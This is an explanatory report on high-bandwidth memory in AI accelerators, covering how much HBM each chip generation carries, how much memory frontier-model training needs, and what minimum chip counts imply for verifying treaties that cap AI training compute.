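# High-bandwidth memory, the minimum number of chips for frontier AI training, and memory supply as a point of verification

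## What high-bandwidth memory does and why chip counts matter to verification

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several chips stacked on top of one another and mounted right beside a processor. Its best-known use is in AI accelerators, the processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, that companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models. The amount of HBM on each accelerator has grown quickly. This growth matters to engineers because memory limits how large a model a given number of accelerators can hold. It would also matter to anyone checking whether a country is keeping an agreement to limit AI development, because most proposals for such checks depend on finding and counting accelerators.

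### Inside an accelerator

People loosely use "AI chip" to mean a package containing several pieces of silicon. A logic die, or sometimes more than one, does the arithmetic. Next to it are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each with 8, 12 or 16 layers of memory on top of a base die that handles the connection to the processor. Tiny vertical wires run through the layers. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, a thin slab of very fine wiring, because the wiring on an ordinary circuit board is too coarse. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than a thousand wires between the processor and each stack of HBM3E, a recent generation. To keep those wires short, the stacks must sit directly against the edge of the logic die, but designers need two of its four edges for links to the rest of the machine. That leaves little room around the die, so memory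 makers stack the memory vertically.

Ordinary server memory uses the same basic technology as HBM, DRAM, but sits on modules across a circuit board from the processor. A module of the current DDR5 type has 288 pins, while an HBM3E stack has 1,024. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes HBM's speed advantage directly to that difference. It gives speeds of about 1.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) for an HBM stack and 0.1 TB/s for a memory chip that connects through a circuit board, and the HBM uses about a fifth of the energy to move each bit. HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines and reaches up to 2 TB/s per stack, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). Large AI machines use both types of memory because HBM costs much more to make and a package has limited room for it.

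A memory's capacity is the number of bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is the number it can move per second. Memories with similar capacities can have very different bandwidths. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 accelerators and 36 conventional processors, has 20 TB of HBM and 17 TB of server memory, but the HBM moves up to 576 TB/s and the server memory 14 TB/s. Reading all of the HBM once takes about 0.035 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the server memory. A logic die does nothing useful while it waits for data, so engineers go to great expense to keep a model's working data in HBM.

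### How training uses memory

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training sets these numbers. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and runs them through the model in batches. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token. The backward pass then works back through the arithmetic to calculate the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The optimizer combines the gradients with running averages from earlier steps and adjusts every parameter slightly before the next batch begins. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

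The memory therefore has to hold the parameters, their gradients, the optimizer's running averages and usually a second, more precise copy of the parameters, which together make up the training state. It also has to hold the intermediate results of the batch in progress. At frontier scale, no single accelerator has room for all this or is fast enough to process the tokens alone, so developers divide the work. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. Developers can give different accelerators different layers of the model, split the arithmetic within a layer among several accelerators, or run many copies of the model on different tokens and pool the gradients. Meta combined all three methods for Llama 3.1 405B, spreading each working copy of the model over 128 accelerators and using more than 16,000 Nvidia H100s in total.

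Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token. The largest open models since then are mostly mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 8 of 256 experts at a time. The accelerators still have to store all 256, since the next token may need any of them. So the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up, while the amount of arithmetic depends more on the smaller number used for each token. This design lets a developer build a very large model (Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters) without a matching rise in computation. Because it increases the need for memory relative to computation, it is a large part of why estimates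 of how many accelerators a training run needs should consider HBM separately.

### Why an inspector counts chips

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap the size of training runs, usually in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a treaty that would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Nobody can count operations from outside a building, but Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because accelerators are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16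 H100s' worth of accelerators outside a monitored facility. If a training run achieves 40% of the hardware's peak speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while 10,000 need about three days.

Accelerators vary widely in speed, so people who write about verification convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI accelerator in 2023 and 2024. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the same speed for an H100, along with 80 GB of HBM. It notes that the larger figure in Nvidia's specifications, 1,979 trillion, applies only when the chip can skip half the work.

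*AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines H100-equivalents differently, comparing accelerators by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The two definitions usually give similar results, because halving the length of the numbers tends to double the speed of every chip. They differ widely for Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, which comes to about 4 H100-equivalents on 16-bit numbers and nearly 9 on 8-bit ones. The figures below use the 16-bit definition.

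Neither definition accounts for memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same 16-bit speed as the H100, even though it has three-quarters more HBM. Scher and colleagues deliberately left memory out because they considered HBM less important for training than operations per second.

### How small a site can get before it disappears

The number of accelerators at a site determines most of what an outsider could notice about it. A site with fewer accelerators can fit in a smaller building, uses less electricity, gives off less heat, and leaves investigators fewer purchases to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that undeclared facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets sharply worse below that.

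Larger sites are easier to spot from a satellite mostly because of their cooling. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual in satellite images. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with what looks like ordinary air conditioning.

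Electricity records present the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough that investigators could conceivably check them all. For data centres above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, not counting the millions of ordinary businesses with a similar load.

The figure of 10,000 is somewhat uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on a single piece of open research, a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test set and missed all of the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out hidden sites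 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The evidence is also about megawatts, which have to be converted into chip counts. Koopmanschap and Barten use roughly one kilowatt per H100. If Epoch AI is right that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, the figure should be about 1.4 kilowatts, since an H100 is rated at 700 watts. Newer hardware moves the conversion the other way because it does more computing per watt. NVIDIA plans on 40,000 Rubin accelerators for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kilowatts each with everything included. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 2,500 Rubins and a little over 6 MW, which is below the level where the satellite program began to fail. A 10 MW site would hold about 16,000 H100-equivalents. A small secret site would probably run less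 efficiently than NVIDIA's showcase design, so the true shift may be smaller. The amount of computing power that can escape notice thus rises as accelerators become more efficient, whether or not they carry more memory.

If inspectors cannot count on finding small sites, they can try to keep accelerators from reaching them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already recommended tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Their reasons included the narrowness of the supply chain and developers' growing ability to train a model on several small clusters at different sites instead of one large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the supply chain is narrow, and expect tracking of new chips to remain effective even when the amounts that matter become small. Tracking new chips does less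 about accelerators already sold. Of the 20.2 million in the Epoch AI data they use, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, and they guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

### Two questions about HBM

If the growth of HBM has greatly lowered the number of accelerators that a frontier training run needs, a forbidden run could fit in buildings that are hard to find. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a mixture-of-experts model of 10 trillion parameters in a month with a quarter of the accelerators that its predecessor, Blackwell, would need. But Rubin also has faster logic and faster links between chips, so the projection does not show how much of the saving comes from memory. A run's memory minimum is the fewest accelerators whose combined HBM can hold the training state and working data, and its compute minimum is the fewest that can finish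 the run within a stated time. More HBM per accelerator directly lowers only the memory minimum, which can be far smaller than the compute minimum. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, Xu and colleagues put the memory minimum at around a hundred, counting only the training state, and the compute minimum for a 60-day run at more than 18,000.

The second question is whether a state or an international body would do better to monitor the supply of HBM than that of logic dies. Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM, and one, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced logic dies, so both are bottlenecks in the supply chain. Today's leading accelerators need both parts. The answer depends on which of the two an inspector could count more reliably and which a cheating state would find harder to do without.

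## How much memory each accelerator generation carries

Nvidia's A100, its main AI accelerator of 2020, originally came with 40 GB of HBM. Rubin, the company's newest, has 288 GB, about seven times as much. Over the same six years, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's accelerators rose almost thirteenfold. A single accelerator can therefore hold far more of a model than it used to, but it has less memory per unit of computing power.

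### Stacks, layers and data lines

An accelerator's memory capacity is the number of stacks in the package times the layers in each stack times the gigabytes in each layer. A Rubin has 8 stacks with 12 layers of 3 GB, for a total of 288 GB. The first A100 had 5 stacks with 8 layers of 1 GB, for a total of 40 GB. The increase is about sevenfold, with a factor of 3 from denser layers, 1.6 from extra stacks and 1.5 from taller stacks.

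None of the three is easy to raise. Each stack needs a place along the edge of a logic die, and Nvidia fit eight by joining two large dies in one package, starting with the B200 of the Blackwell generation. Denser layers depend on general progress in DRAM, and HBM is less dense than ordinary DRAM because its vertical wires take up space. Patel and colleagues compare two products from the Korean memory maker SK Hynix and find that ordinary DDR4 memory fits 85% more data into a square millimetre than HBM3.

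The height of a stack is limited because its top has to be level with the logic die beside it. The limit was 720 micrometres up to HBM3E. Memory makers fitted in more layers by grinding each one thinner and narrowing the gaps between them, but thin layers warp and break easily, and 12 layers nearly fill the space. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, has since raised the limit to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. This leaves room for 16 layers.

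Each added layer also makes a defective stack more likely. By the simple formula Patel and colleagues use, if each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks are bonded without a failure, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks. Real losses are probably worse, because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over many. Power for the upper layers also has to pass through the lower ones, and DRAM tolerates heat poorly.

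A package's bandwidth is the number of stacks times the number of data lines in each stack times the speed of each line. A Rubin stack has 2,048 data lines running at 9.375 gigabits per second, so it moves 2.4 TB/s, and eight stacks move 19.2 TB/s. The number of layers doesn't affect bandwidth, since an 8-layer stack has as many data lines as a 12-layer stack and can move data just as fast.

### The specifications

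The table lists the manufacturers' advertised maximums. The 16-bit speeds are for dense arithmetic, which skips no calculations. The last column shows memory capacity divided by speed in H100-equivalents.

| Accelerator | Year | Capacity (GB) | HBM type | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | GB per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 40 GB | 2020 | 40 | HBM2 | 1.6 | 312 | 127 |
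| Nvidia A100 80 GB | 2020 | 80 | HBM2E | 2.0 | 312 | 254 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 | HBM3 | 3.35 | 989 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 | HBM3E | 4.8 | 989 | 141 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 180 or 192 | HBM3E | 8 | 2,250–2,500 | 76–79 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 288 | HBM3E | 8 | 2,500 | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 288 | HBM4 | 19.2 | 4,000 | 71 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 192 | HBM3 | 5.3 | 1,307 | 145 |
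| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 288 | HBM3E | 8 | 2,500 | 114 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 432 | HBM4 | 19.6 | – | – |
| Google TPU7x | 2025 | 192 | HBM3E | 7.4 | 2,307 | 82 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 128 | HBM2E | 3.2 | about 800 | about 160 |

The last two cells for the MI455X are blank because AMD has promoted the chip on its 4-bit and 8-bit speeds. Huawei's 2025 roadmap listed two successors to the 910C for 2026, both called Ascend 950, with 128 GB and 144 GB of memory of Huawei's own design.

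Nvidia sells the same generation in servers with 8 accelerators and in racks with 72, with slightly different specifications. The B300 and Rubin rows describe the rack versions. According to Nvidia, the B200 and B300 both run at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in an 8-accelerator server.

The two capacities listed for the B200, 192 GB and 180 GB, probably describe the same physical memory. Eight stacks, each with eight 3 GB layers, hold 192 GB, and the server seller SabrePC lists that figure in *Purpose built for HPC & AI*. Another seller, Source Code, lists 1,440 GB for an eight-accelerator server, or 180 GB each, and NVIDIA's own total of 1.4 TB fits the lower figure. NVIDIA most likely disables 12 GB per accelerator, which would let it sell packages with small memory faults, though it doesn't give a reason on its page.

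Other accelerators show similar gaps. The H200 has six stacks that should hold 144 GB, but Nvidia advertises 141 GB. Each B300 has 288 GB in a rack but a little over 260 GB in an eight-accelerator server, which has 2.1 TB in total. For Rubin, ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives a final server total of 2 TB, down from a planned 2.3 TB. That is about 250 GB per accelerator, close to what seven of its eight stacks would hold. Inspectors who estimated HBM stocks from advertised capacities could therefore undercount the memory in a server by about an eighth.

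### Which has grown fastest

| Measure | A100 40 GB to Rubin, 2020–2026 | Yearly growth | H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7.2 times | 39% | 3.6 times | 38% |
| Bandwidth | 12.3 times | 52% | 5.7 times | 55% |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 12.8 times | 53% | 4.0 times | 42% |

Over the whole period, memory bandwidth and 16-bit arithmetic speed grew at nearly the same rate, while memory capacity grew much more slowly. Since the H100, bandwidth has grown faster than both capacity and 16-bit speed. The gap between capacity and arithmetic speed is wider for the shorter number formats that developers now often use in training. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose by an average of 72% a year.

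The growth rate of memory capacity depends heavily on which chip you start from. Nvidia doubled the A100's memory from 40 GB to 80 GB before the end of 2020, and the H100, released two years later, also had 80 GB. Capacity grew only 24% a year from the 80 GB A100 to Rubin. It tends to jump in the middle of a generation, when Nvidia adds memory but keeps the logic much the same. The B300 had 50% more memory than the B200 but was no faster at 16-bit computation, and the H200 was a similar upgrade to the H100.

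The last column of the specification table, memory per H100-equivalent, matters most for anyone who counts computing power in those units. Rubin has 71 GB per H100-equivalent, less than the H100 itself. Nvidia's latest accelerators hold more memory in total mainly because each one is bigger, with two large logic dies where the H100 had one. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Rubin would have about 710 TB of HBM, while the same computing power in H200s would have 1,410 TB.

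AMD has often put more HBM on its accelerators than Nvidia has. The MI300X had 192 GB when Nvidia's best accelerator on the market had 80 GB, and the MI455X has 50% more than Rubin, although the MI355X only matched the B300. A developer trying to fit a model on as few accelerators as possible would consider AMD first.

Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the accelerators that Blackwell needs. It repeats the projection for its eight-accelerator servers training DeepSeek-R1 on 15 trillion tokens, and credits the saving to 4 times the speed on 4-bit numbers, 1.6 times the memory and twice the bandwidth between accelerators. If memory alone determined the number of accelerators, 1.6 times as much would reduce it by at most 37.5%. With the final capacity of 2 TB per server, the ratio drops to about 1.4 and the saving to less than 30%. The fourfold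 gain in arithmetic speed matches the projected saving by itself, so memory probably contributes little to it.

More memory per accelerator may not reduce the number of accelerators that developers use in practice. Patel and colleagues observe that developers soon build larger models to fill any new HBM and drop the memory-saving techniques they had relied on.

### What HBM4 changed

Nvidia's move to HBM4 has so far increased bandwidth greatly but not capacity. The B300 and its HBM4 successor, Rubin, both have eight 12-layer stacks and 288 GB. Nvidia's specifications give the B300 8 TB/s of bandwidth, or 1 TB/s per stack. Each Rubin stack moves 2.4 times as much, because HBM4 doubled the number of data lines per stack from the 1,024 used in every earlier generation, and each line in Rubin runs about 20% faster than in the B300.

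The HBM4 standard allows larger stacks of up to 64 GB (16 layers of 4 GB each), so eight stacks could hold 512 GB. AMD's MI455X instead reaches higher capacity by using more stacks, with twelve of 36 GB each. Its data lines run about a third slower than Rubin's, but it has 50% more stacks, so its total bandwidth is slightly higher.

Nvidia changed Rubin's memory bandwidth target more than once. It announced the accelerator in 2025 with 13 TB/s (TweakTown, *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, 2025). In January 2026 it raised the target to 22.2 TB/s, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) attributed to competition from the MI455X. That autumn Nvidia quietly edited its specifications (Amir, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, 2026), and it now lists 19.2 TB/s for the rack version.

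According to ServerNews, the cut lowered the speed of each data line from about 10.75 gigabits per second to 9.375. The HBM4 standard specifies 8, which corresponds to 2 TB/s per stack. Nvidia did not change Rubin's arithmetic speed. The cut is a reason to treat figures for unreleased accelerators with caution, including the much larger ones for Rubin's successor.

That successor, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027, and Nvidia designed it around HBM4E, the next version of HBM. HBM4E lets customers design their own base die. Nvidia already has such a design, which it offers to companies that build their own processors to connect to Nvidia's. The design is meant to provide up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, and it moves some of the memory circuitry off the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*.

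### Rubin Ultra and the move to shorter stacks

The Rubin Ultra that Nvidia showed in 2026 had four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E in a single package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. That would be more than three and a half times Rubin's capacity, about a year after Rubin. By August, however, Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory in case it could not buy enough HBM.

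Much of the public information about those tests comes from one report by The Information, an American technology outlet. 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, relays that Nvidia had tested at least three samples within a few weeks, some with only 192 or 256 GB. Both are less than the 288 GB in the Rubin already on sale. Some samples had 8 layers instead of 12, and some used HBM4 instead of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* adds that some had fewer than the 16 stacks Nvidia had announced.

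The announced terabyte across 16 stacks is 64 GB per stack, which requires 16 layers of 4 GB each. The 12-layer stacks that 권 describes as the original plan would give only 768 GB with 4 GB layers, so either the report is imprecise or the plan had already been scaled back. With 8 layers instead of 12, the total would be 512 GB, or 384 GB with the 3 GB layers used in Rubin's HBM4. The two sizes that Nvidia reportedly tested, 256 GB and 192 GB, are exactly half of those totals. The simplest explanation is that both samples had 8 stacks of 8 layers, one with 4 GB layers and the other with 3 GB layers.

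If Rubin Ultra comes out in 2027 with 1 TB, Nvidia's memory capacity per accelerator will have grown about 67% a year since the H100. The rate would be 26% with 256 GB and 19% with 192 GB. In *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, Li (2026) expects that a smaller capacity could make cloud companies and AI developers reconsider how many accelerators they need for large models.

The current Rubin may also undergo this change. Wang (2026) reported in late August, in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK Hynix to make more of the HBM4 for Rubin systems in 8-layer stacks. The reasons given were heat, packaging yield and tight supply. A Rubin with eight 8-layer stacks would hold 192 GB, a third less than it does now, so a developer would need 50% more Rubins to hold the same model.

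A shorter stack keeps all 2,048 data lines, so its bandwidth need not fall. That makes 8 layers attractive when memory is expensive. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, links the change in Rubin Ultra to this tradeoff, saying that rising prices led Nvidia to put more weight on bandwidth and total system cost. Cutting the number of stacks, as Nvidia seems to have done in some Rubin Ultra samples, is a bigger sacrifice because it removes data lines as well as capacity.

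Shorter stacks also let the same supply of memory equip more accelerators. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported on 2 December that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month. A thousand racks use 72,000 accelerators and 576,000 stacks, which at 12 layers each contain about 6.9 million layers of memory. Those layers could instead make 864,000 8-layer stacks, enough for 108,000 accelerators, provided Nvidia could get the extra logic dies and base dies. An inspector who tracked gigabytes would see no change in supply even though the number of accelerators had risen by half.

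As of August, Nvidia had not fixed Rubin Ultra's final specification or price, according to 권. After a report that the rack for Rubin Ultra had slipped to 2028, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact. In late October, Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, cited ZDNet Korea in reporting that Samsung and SK Hynix aimed to start volume shipments of the shorter 8-layer stacks in the second quarter of 2027, and that Nvidia was still reconsidering the memory for Rubin Ultra.

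## The fewest chips that can hold a model during training

A Rubin chip has 288 GB of HBM, enough to store 144 billion parameters at two bytes (16 bits) each. Training needs about eight times as much memory per parameter, so one Rubin could hold the training state of at most 18 billion parameters. The largest open model, Kimi K3, has more than 150 times that many.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

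Most estimates of training memory still follow the calculation in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019). The calculation assumes mixed-precision training, in which accelerators do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers for speed but keep some values as 32-bit numbers for accuracy. It also assumes the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every parameter.

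| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B (TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 |
| Master copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 1.62 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 1.62 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 1.62 |
| Total | 16 | 6.48 |

The parameters appear twice because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record the updates. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers now use, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. A single update is usually much smaller than that, so rounding would erase it. The optimizer therefore adds each update to the 32-bit master copy, then rounds the result to make a new 16-bit copy for the next batch.

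Rajbhandari and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to show that training needs far more memory than the parameters alone. The parameters take up 3 GB in 16-bit form, but the full training state takes 24 GB, and at the time a 32 GB accelerator couldn't train the model with standard software.

Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and real runs use more or less. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, with 16-bit parameters but 32-bit gradients, which together take 6 bytes per parameter. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives their total as roughly 6 TB. K2 saved memory on its optimizer, a version of Muon, which keeps one running average per parameter where Adam keeps two.

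The state of Kimi K3 was smaller still when the company Applied Compute fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports a full checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, of around 28 TB. That is 10 bytes per parameter, the total for 16-bit parameters, a 32-bit master copy and two 16-bit running averages. Developers can shrink the state in several other ways, so the counts below describe conventional training and aren't a physical limit.

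### Activations and other working data

The size of the training state depends only on the model, while activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass, take more memory when the accelerators process more tokens at once. Activations can easily take more memory than the state. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that training GPT-2 with a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each takes 60 GB for activations and 24 GB for the state.

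The usual way to reduce activation memory is to store only some of the activations and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This cuts GPT-2's activations to about 8 GB but increases computation by about a third. It helps less as models grow. A 100-billion-parameter model of the same design would still have about 60 GB of activations for a batch of 32.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) breaks down the memory needed to train a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, on 256 accelerators. Without memory-saving techniques, each would need 199.5 GB, about two and a half times the memory of an H100. Activations take up 131 GB of this. The master copy and running averages take up 32.1 GB, or 8.2 TB across all 256 accelerators. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters by this count, which works out to 12 bytes per parameter, as the 2019 account predicts.

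The remaining 36.4 GB holds parameters and gradients, more than twice what a single copy would need even with 32-bit gradients. Most of the excess is probably duplication. In this layout, each accelerator working on a given set of layers holds its own share of the experts but a full copy of everything else in those layers.

Software also heavily affects how much memory activations take. Feng and Bertoncini found that one function inside K3's experts used more than 100 GB on each accelerator when each held about 100,000 tokens. Standard software was saving six 32-bit copies of an intermediate result. They rewrote the function to save only its input, as 16-bit numbers, which freed about 90 GB on each B300, a third of its HBM. Together with a change that saved server memory, this reduced the number of accelerators per copy of the model by about 40%. Switching from 180 GB accelerators to 288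 GB ones would have reduced the number by about as much.

Buffers and fragmentation take up smaller amounts of memory. The software often copies gradients into one long block before the accelerators pool them, because the links between accelerators are more efficient with large transfers. For GPT-2, this block takes 6 GB at 32-bit precision. Memory also becomes fragmented, with free space scattered in pieces too small for the next large request. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail for lack of memory when more than 30% of it was still free.

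### How developers divide the training state

Running a full copy of the model on every accelerator speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each one needs, which stays at 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB accelerators, however many they used.

The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) removes the duplicates in three stages. In stage 1, each accelerator keeps the master copy and running averages for only its own slice of the parameters. It updates that slice and sends the new values to the others. Stage 2 also limits each accelerator to the gradients for its slice. Stage 3 divides the 16-bit parameters as well. Each accelerator then has to collect a layer's parameters from the others just before using them and discard them afterwards, which raises the traffic between accelerators by half.

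For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 accelerators, the state on each one falls from 120 GB to 31 GB after stage 1, 17 GB after stage 2 and 1.9 GB after stage 3. Only stage 3 lets developers pool a cluster's entire memory. According to the calculator in *LLMBox* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), accelerators with 80 GB can't train even a 6.7-billion-parameter model if each holds a full copy, but 16 of them can train a 70-billion-parameter model with stage 3.

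Developers of the largest models now mostly combine the earlier stages of ZeRO with other ways of splitting the model. Under stage 1, each accelerator still needs 4 bytes per parameter, plus its slice of the optimizer's values, according to *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025). With a trillion parameters, each accelerator would need 4 TB before counting that slice, far more than any accelerator has. So developers first divide the layers and experts among accelerators, then apply ZeRO across the copies of the model.

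Moonshot did this for Kimi K2 with stage 1. On a large cluster, each accelerator's slice of the optimizer values took up negligible memory. According to *Kimi K3*, an independent programmer's reconstruction of the published design, Moonshot used a form of stage 2 for K3 and kept the gradient slices in ordinary server memory.

The division is harder with Muon than with Adam. Adam updates every parameter separately, so a slice can begin and end anywhere, but Muon needs the gradients of a whole matrix of parameters at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes assigning complete matrices to accelerators, with no more than five on each for the parts of the model outside the experts. These matrices don't divide evenly, so every accelerator reserves as much memory as the fullest one needs, which usually takes less than 10% more memory. The experts have so many matrices that they divide almost evenly.

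### The memory minimum

If the software can divide the state perfectly, the memory minimum follows from the total. Xu and colleagues write it as

N<sub>mem</sub> = (P × b + M) ÷ (η × H), rounded up,

where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes of training state per parameter, M the working memory for activations and buffers, and H the HBM on each accelerator. The usable fraction, η, allows for fragmentation, memory that the software reserves and some headroom.

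They set η at 0.8, the cautious end of the range of about 0.8 to 0.9 that common software allows. Memory use in a reported training run supports this choice. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C, a package of two dies with 64 GB each, which the software treats as separate devices. Memory use on each device peaked at 51.7 to 54.6 GB, or 81% to 85% of capacity, and the engineers considered the remaining margin narrow.

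For Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bytes per parameter comes to 6,480 GB. An H100 has 64 GB of usable memory by this rule, so the minimum is 102 H100s. Xu and colleagues also give minimums of 58 H200s, 45 B200s or 29 of AMD's MI355Xs. These figures leave out activations (M is zero). The table applies the same calculation to larger models.

| Model | Parameters | 40 GB (A100) | 80 GB (H100) | 141 GB (H200) | 180 GB (B200) | 288 GB (Rubin, B300, MI355X) | 432 GB (MI455X) |
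|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 | 102 | 58 | 45 | 29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 | 168 | 96 | 75 | 47 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 520 | 260 | 148 | 116 | 73 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 | 400 | 227 | 178 | 112 | 75 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 | 700 | 398 | 312 | 195 | 130 |

Along each row, the minimum number of chips is inversely proportional to the memory on each accelerator. Holding the training state of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 800 of the first A100s but only 112 Rubins.

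Activations can change these numbers a good deal, especially for accelerators with little memory. Tang and colleagues have a formula for fully divided training in which each accelerator processes its own sequences and recalculates most activations. For Llama 3.1 405B, with one sequence of 8,192 tokens per accelerator, it gives about 48 GB of activations on each. That leaves only 16 GB of an H100's usable memory for the training state, so the minimum rises from 102 chips to about 400. An accelerator with 288 GB still has 182 GB of usable memory left, so its minimum rises only from 29 to 36.

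By this calculation, 3.6 times as much HBM reduces the number of accelerators needed by a factor of about 11. The real effect is probably smaller, because developers can split the arithmetic on each sequence among several accelerators, which also divides many of the activations. Meta fitted each copy of Llama 3.1 405B on far fewer than 400 H100s. Still, counting only the training state somewhat understates how much extra HBM reduces the number of accelerators.

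### Larger models have used up much of the gain

In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would need 16 TB of memory during training, which they proposed to spread over 1,024 accelerators. Xu and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 625 of the 32 GB accelerators available then, or 70 Rubins today. Growth in HBM per chip has therefore reduced the minimum number of chips needed to hold a model of fixed size by almost nine-tenths.

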